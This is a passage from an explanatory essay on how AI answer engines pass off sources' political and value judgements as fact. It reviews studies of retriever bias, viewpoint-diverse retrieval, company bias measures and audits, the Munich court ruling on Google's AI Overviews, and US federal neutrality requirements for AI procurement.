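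The source named for an argument can change how a model rates it. Loi collected 2,976 ratings of short political arguments from five chat models and an automatic evaluator, changing only the organisation named as the source. GPT-6 Sol gave an argument about national security an average rating of 0.359 when it was attributed to the anti-war group CODEPINK, and 0.639 when it was attributed to College Republicans. For an argument about civil rights, the ratings were almost equal, at 0.742 and 0.721, so the model wasn't simply biased against CODEPINK. It may have marked the first argument down because an anti-war group seemed unlikely to make it, though that is a reason to doubt the attribution rather than the argument.

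GPT-4o showed little sign of this behavior. The study had no version without a named source, so it can't show whether naming CODEPINK lowered the rating or naming College Republicans raised it. In an earlier and less rigorous test, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote in one conversation that an argument's strength shouldn't depend on who makes it, and in another that it is important to consider the source. It didn't explain when each principle applies.

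Paying attention to sources has its own dangers. A model may rely on stereotypes about what a group would say, or believe a famous newspaper too readily. Loi wants systems to judge separately how good the argument is, how credible the source is, and whether the source really said it, and to show their reasoning.

Answer engines often show none of this. *Understanding political bias and information transparency in the age of AI* examined the searches ChatGPT ran and the pages it retrieved when asked about political leaders. ChatGPT repeatedly consulted some sources, such as Wikipedia, but rarely cited them, and it usually classed them as untrustworthy when asked to rate them. Its ratings were consistent from one run to the next, which suggests that training had given the model stable judgements about which sources to trust. If those judgements affect what goes into an answer, an answer that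 leaves out the speakers' names still depends on its sources, and readers can't judge those sources for themselves.

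## What has been tried against it?

A remedy can change which pages an engine retrieves, how the model writes about them or what the reader sees. Companies and governments have also set standards for the finished answer. Most remedies researchers have tested target political lean, which is easier to measure than whether an engine attributes the judgements it repeats.

### Retraining the retriever

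Many retrieval systems rank passages with an embedder, a small model that turns the question and every passage into vectors, and pick the passage whose vector is closest to the question's. In *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) tried to cancel out a whole system's political lean by retraining its embedder. The original embedder and most of the language models they tested leaned liberal, so they trained the embedder to rank conservative passages higher and liberal ones lower. They varied the training to produce 60 embedders and tested 20 of them with six language models.

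The test had 200 political questions with two possible answers each. Asked about the minimum wage, for instance, a model could answer that raising it improves living standards for low-paid workers or that it costs jobs. The model read one retrieved passage and chose. A system that always chose the liberal answer scored −1, and one that always chose the conservative answer scored 1. The team described the results with an equation:

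R = s × E + L + ε

R is the lean of the system's answers, E is the lean of the retrieved passages, and L is the lean of the model's answers without retrieval. The sensitivity, s, is how much the answers change when the passages change. The last term, ε, covers everything else, such as passages that have little to do with the question.

| Model | Lean without retrieval | Lean with the original embedder (E = −0.43) | Value of E at which the answers balanced |
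|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | −0.85 | −0.50 | 0.40 |
| Llama 405B | −0.81 | −0.47 | 0.04 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.81 | −0.52 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.22 |

For Llama 8B and Mistral, the passages had to lean well to the right before the answers balanced. A neutral retriever therefore doesn't guarantee a neutral system, which is the paper's main point. The correction needed also differs between models, and Kim and colleagues offer no way to know it before testing. In some further tests, the model leaned so strongly and responded so little to the passages that no embedder could balance it.

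The equation explains less than it seems to. Llama 405B's answers were balanced (R = 0) when E was 0.04, even though L, the model's own lean, was −0.81. For any sensitivity between 0 and 1, ε must then have been about 0.8, so the term for "everything else" offset nearly all of the model's lean. Perhaps the model mostly set aside its own view once it had a passage to read, as models often did in Triedman and Shmatikov's experiment.

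The retraining made retrieval slightly worse. On a general test of whether the top result is relevant, the original embedder scored 0.526, and the retrained versions that balanced the political answers scored between 0.481 and 0.526. Kim and colleagues call the loss minimal, but a search company might not accept a loss of about 9%, the largest measured, to balance political answers when most queries are about something else.

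A bigger problem is that the score is an average over many questions. A system that gave the liberal answer to half of them and the conservative answer to the rest would score zero, even though every answer took a side. In the rent dispute, an engine could reach the same average by presenting the union's verdict as fact half the time and the landlords' verdict as fact the other half.

### Retrieving more viewpoints

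An engine can also look for passages that add something to the ones it already has. *Learning Marginal Viewpoint Utility for Budgeted Evidence Selection in RAG* (2026) and *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions* (2026) both cite a well-known method from 1998, maximal marginal relevance. It gives each remaining passage a score:

score = λ × (similarity to the question) − (1 − λ) × (similarity to the closest passage already chosen)

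The designer sets λ between 0 and 1, and a lower value favours variety. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the engine has already chosen the tenants' union's page. A tenant's blog that repeats the union's opinion in different words has a similarity of 0.8 to the question and 0.4 to the union's page, so it scores 0.2. A rebuttal from the landlords' association that quotes the union line by line has a similarity of 0.8 to the question and 0.9 to the union's page, so it scores −0.05. The engine therefore chooses the blog, and both of its sources express the same opinion.

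Variety of wording is thus a poor substitute for variety of opinion, and two newer papers try to select for opinion directly. The first is about choosing passages by the viewpoint each one adds when there is room for only a few. The second, *DIVERGE* (2026), builds viewpoints into the search. One of its prompts turns an answer into a question, which the system uses to retrieve pages for a particular viewpoint. Another has the model revise an existing answer to favour a given "perspective to prioritize", without adding new facts. This prompt also requires claims to be "appropriately qualified", which may help to keep hedges.

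But a person or a model has to select which perspectives to name. For the rent law, the union and the landlords are obvious choices. Others might be people still looking for a first flat, the council that enforces the cap, or a party that wants to abolish private landlords, but an engine with room for four passages can't include them all.

Every rule for choosing which views to include favours some over others. Counting web pages favours whoever publishes most. Counting supporters leaves out small groups, including some that the law affects badly. Asking experts works for forecasts but not for values, and giving each view one place would put fringe ideas next to well-supported ones.

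Which source fills the last place can matter a great deal. In Triedman and Shmatikov's test, a single dissenting argument reversed most of one model's answers. Finding a missing viewpoint may therefore correct a one-sided answer, but whoever fills that last place may also decide what the answer concludes. Lai and colleagues found that even balanced sources don't guarantee an unslanted answer.

### Instructions and training

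At the writing stage, the obvious remedy is to tell the model: "If a statement is a judgement, name who made it, keep their doubts, and mention any serious disagreement." This instruction is easy to add, but the model can follow it only when it recognises a judgement, and judgements written in a factual style are the hardest to recognise.

The closest evidence from systems with live search is Bridgman and Owen's Canadian audit. Models named the news outlet in most answers when the question named it and asked for citations. This suggests that models can name outlets when told to, but it doesn't show whether they can identify who an outlet is quoting.

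Other researchers have tried to make models more neutral in general. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and two co-authors found that many Americans see a left-leaning slant in popular models. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, they also showed that a small change to the prompt made many models more neutral, and that more users trusted the result. Schaul (2026) reports in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, a Washington Post article, that the study asked 10,000 Americans to judge the answers. They preferred neutral answers even to ones that matched their own party's position.

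That is encouraging for companies, because it means they can be neutral without losing users. But the study measured the slant that readers perceived, and readers don't easily recognise a laundered judgement as somebody's opinion. If a company trained a model on such ratings, "The law places an unfair burden on small owners" might score better than "The landlords are furious about the law", although only the first adopts the landlords' view.

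Training a model on a different standard may avoid this. *Improving Neutral Point-of-View Generation with Data- and Parameter-Efficient RL* (2025) uses reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. The result depends on whether the score rewards attributing judgements to their sources or only a calm tone. The training may also fail to carry over to search, as Claude Opus 4's answers on gun control suggested.

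None of these studies tested whether an instruction or extra training reduces unattributed judgements in a working answer engine. A company could test this fairly cheaply by running the same questions and pages through its system with and without the instruction. People would then count the unattributed judgements, dropped hedges and omitted disagreements in the answers, as well as any undisputed facts that were needlessly attributed.

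### Labels, comparisons and chosen sources

A label beside a sentence could tell readers that its source is a trade association, a campaign group or a government. In the AI Overviews that a German court examined this year, a link symbol followed some parts of the text, and readers had to click it to see the sources. A label could go in the same place and would reach the many people who never click. In the interviews by Barchas-Lichtenstein and colleagues, people judged answers by the names of the cited sites, so they might well notice a label such as "landlords' association".

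Someone would first have to classify the sources, which is hard, as the gaps in Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings and the disagreement over Al Jazeera show. A left-to-right scale doesn't help with a page on which a manufacturer praises its own dishwasher. A label for a whole page also doesn't identify who is speaking in a given passage. "News agency" would be accurate for the Reuters article on aspartame, although much of it quoted the sweetener industry.

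It is unclear whether labels would change what readers believe. In experiments, labelling a message as AI-written didn't make it less persuasive, and warning people about a biased autocomplete tool made no meaningful difference. But those labels and warnings were about the AI. A label that names an interested party may work better, because it gives readers a specific reason for doubt.

A comparison view would show the union's and the landlords' positions side by side, as AllSides does with news coverage. This would keep the speakers separate and meet some of Shah and Bender's objections. But readers would have to do more work, and the designer would still have to choose which positions to show.

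Readers can also choose their sources. In a line above *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025), for example, Axios invites readers to add it as a preferred source so that Google shows them more of its stories. If answer engines worked the same way, readers would at least know whose outlook they were getting. But most people would probably choose outlets they already agree with, so the answers would become more one-sided.

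### What the companies measure

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all say they want their chatbots to be fair on political questions. OpenAI told The Washington Post that ChatGPT is built "to be objective by default". Google said Gemini gives balanced responses that don't favour any ideology, and Anthropic said it trains Claude to treat different political viewpoints equally.

OpenAI has published a measure of political bias. MediaPost reports that when bias emerged, it usually took one of three forms: the model presented a political view as its own instead of attributing it to a source, covered only one side where several deserved attention, or used language that amplified the user's slant. The first form is very close to the second condition for laundering, so the measure covers the relevant kind of sentence. According to Axios, the company found 30% less bias in GPT-5 than in its earlier models.

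But OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* leaves web search out of the evaluation because it involves "separate systems for retrieval and source selection". If ChatGPT searches the web, finds the tenants' union's page and repeats its verdict as fact, the evaluation won't record it, though the same sentence would count against the model if it came from training alone. Leaving search out makes the model easier to study, but it excludes the situation in which a source's judgement is most likely to enter the answer.

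Anthropic scores models for even-handedness with an automated test. Briefly's *Anthropic's bot bias test shows Grok and Gemini are more "evenhanded"* gives 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Newer models have since replaced these. Anthropic acknowledged that there is no agreed definition or measure of political bias. The reported scores don't distinguish answers based on search results from other answers, so they can't show how the models treat their sources.

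The Washington Post got much less favourable results in June 2026. It asked each model more than two dozen political questions and told it to answer each in no more than 30 words. A reporter recorded whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* and The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* give the figures and some of the model versions.

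| Model | Answers with only left-leaning positions |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Arya, from the right-wing social network Gab | 50% |
| Anthropic's Claude | 43% |
| xAI's Grok | 40% |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

GPT-5.5 gave a wholly right-leaning answer only once. It also endorsed single-payer health care, higher taxes on the wealthy and abolishing the electoral college. Gab advertises Arya as "built with Christian values and conservative principles", yet half of its answers were wholly left-leaning. So a company can't easily set a model's politics even when it wants to.

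The figures don't directly contradict the companies' own. OpenAI's 30% is an improvement on its older models, so it gives little indication of how far from balanced the new ones are. OpenAI and Google both said they couldn't reproduce the one-sided answers, but the Post had asked each question five times and found the results fairly stable.

Anthropic objected that Claude usually has more space to add context. The 30-word limit was tight, but an answer can describe the law and attribute a position to each side in 28 words: "The law caps rent increases at 3% a year. The tenants' union calls it a long-overdue protection; the landlords' association says it will leave fewer flats to let."

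Presenting both sides isn't always an improvement. When the Post asked AI models whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources, only Gemini offered an argument in favour. This made Gemini more balanced by the Post's measure, but many people would say it made a fringe position look respectable.

The Post doesn't mention web search in describing its method, so its test probably shows what the models add from their training. Another test did grade the choice of sources. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. On elections, 90% of answers failed on at least one of accuracy, bias and source selection. Nearly 36% contained a factual error, so the 90% isn't a rate of bias.

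### The Munich ruling

A German court has ruled that the text of an AI Overview is Google's own statement. In January 2026, a search for a Munich publisher's online shop and the word "Betrugsmasche" (scam), which Google's autocomplete had suggested, produced an overview that began with "Yes". It described the shop as known for dubious business practices and linked it to companies accused of luring customers into unwanted subscriptions. The publisher had nothing to do with those companies, and the first source cited in the overview was a law firm's article that didn't mention the publisher.

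In May, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, granted the publisher and its subsidiary most of the injunction they had asked for. Google may not repeat the banned claims, and each violation could cost it up to €250,000. German courts had previously held search engines liable for other people's pages only after someone had reported an obvious violation. The court gave several reasons for treating AI Overviews differently:

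- The overview summarised and assessed the results in its own words and under its own headings, and answered the question with a "yes".
- It made claims that none of the linked pages contained.
- Google can compare an overview with its sources without contacting the people who wrote them.
- The publisher couldn't have sued the authors of the linked pages, because they had never made the false claims.

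Google argued that readers could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that readers have no reason to check a statement that is complete in itself, and compared this to a false newspaper headline, for which the newspaper is liable even if the article corrects it. It added that overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. The court's view seems realistic, given how rarely people click.

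The ruling is preliminary, and Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported in June that Google would appeal. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's commentary, describes how a Berlin court took a different view four days after the Munich decision. The Berlin court held that users understand AI summaries as drawn from other people's websites, and that the operator only supplies the technical means. That case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, not reputation, so both decisions can stand for now.

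### Why liability hardly reaches value judgements

Under German law, a court can ban a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation, but opinions are neither true nor false, and freedom of expression protects even harsh and unreasonable ones.

The Munich court did ban two opinions. It classed "known for dubious business practices" as mainly a value judgement, but banned it because it rested on the false connection with the other companies. It also treated the claim that the publisher lured customers into unwanted subscriptions as an opinion, and banned it because Google had shown no facts to support it. The court gave these opinions less protection because an algorithm had produced them, so they didn't express any person's conviction. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* says this argument weakened Google's position when the court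 weighed the competing interests. The argument could matter in later cases because it applies to every opinion in an AI answer.

The ruling also covers some claims that the overview may have taken from customers. Google pointed to reviews with complaints about undelivered subscriptions and poor service. The court held that Google had made such complaints its own by stating them as facts, and that reviews by unknown users didn't prove them. If the overview had written "some customers say that they paid and received nothing", the case for treating the claim as Google's own would have been weaker, though the court might still have ruled against Google.

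None of this would help with "The law is a long-overdue protection." The sentence need not rest on any false fact, and a law has no reputation to defend in court. The landlords may think the answer unfair, but it doesn't mention them. Slant that comes from the choice of facts is even harder to challenge legally. The publisher also wanted to stop Google from claiming that the publisher sold subscriptions in a dubious way. It lost on that point because neither overview contained the claim. Readers might have inferred it, but the court held that it can't ban an opinion that readers form themselves.

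These limits make sense, because a court that could ban slanted opinions would have to decide which opinions are slanted. Liability may still lead a cautious AI company to attribute more criticism to the people who made it, or to leave the criticism out, which is simpler. Grünecker warns that broad liability encourages overly restrictive moderation. Companies with lawyers would then get milder answers about themselves, whether or not the complaints were justified.

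European rules on AI add little here. The Munich court found that the EU's AI Act gives people in the publisher's position only a right to complain to a supervisory authority. According to Grünecker, the EU's non-binding code of practice on the transparency of AI-generated content concentrates on disclosure and managing risks, and doesn't treat a company as the author of everything its model writes.

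### Neutrality as a condition of sale

The US government has tried to influence models through what it buys. In December 2025, the White House budget director told federal agencies to write two principles into new contracts for language models (Vought, 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*). His memo carries out President Trump's order against "woke AI". The first principle, truth-seeking, requires models to be accurate and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Applied to an answer engine, this would favour keeping a source's hedges.

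The second principle is ideological neutrality. Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's output unless the user prompts them or can readily see them. An engine that repeats the union's verdict from a web page would probably not break this rule, because nobody encoded the verdict on purpose. The exception for prompts covers many leading questions, and a company could argue that a link lets users readily see a judgement. The rule might be a bigger obstacle to Kim and colleagues' remedy, since training an embedder to favour conservative passages is a deliberate political choice even if it balances the answers.

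Agencies must ask vendors for a usage policy, a document describing the model, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. They may ask for more, including bias test results and the instructions a model follows when a matter is "subject to individual interpretation". If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The US Department of Energy (2026) has since issued its own guidance on applying the principles.

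The memo covers only what agencies buy, exempts national security systems and expires after two years unless the budget office extends it. Hickok (2026) criticises it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Self-evaluation is a particular problem for answer engines if vendors submit tests that leave out web search, as OpenAI's test does. Agencies may also ask about features that make a model cite its sources, but an engine with such features could still present a source's judgement as fact, for example by writing "The law is a long-overdue protection" and adding a link.
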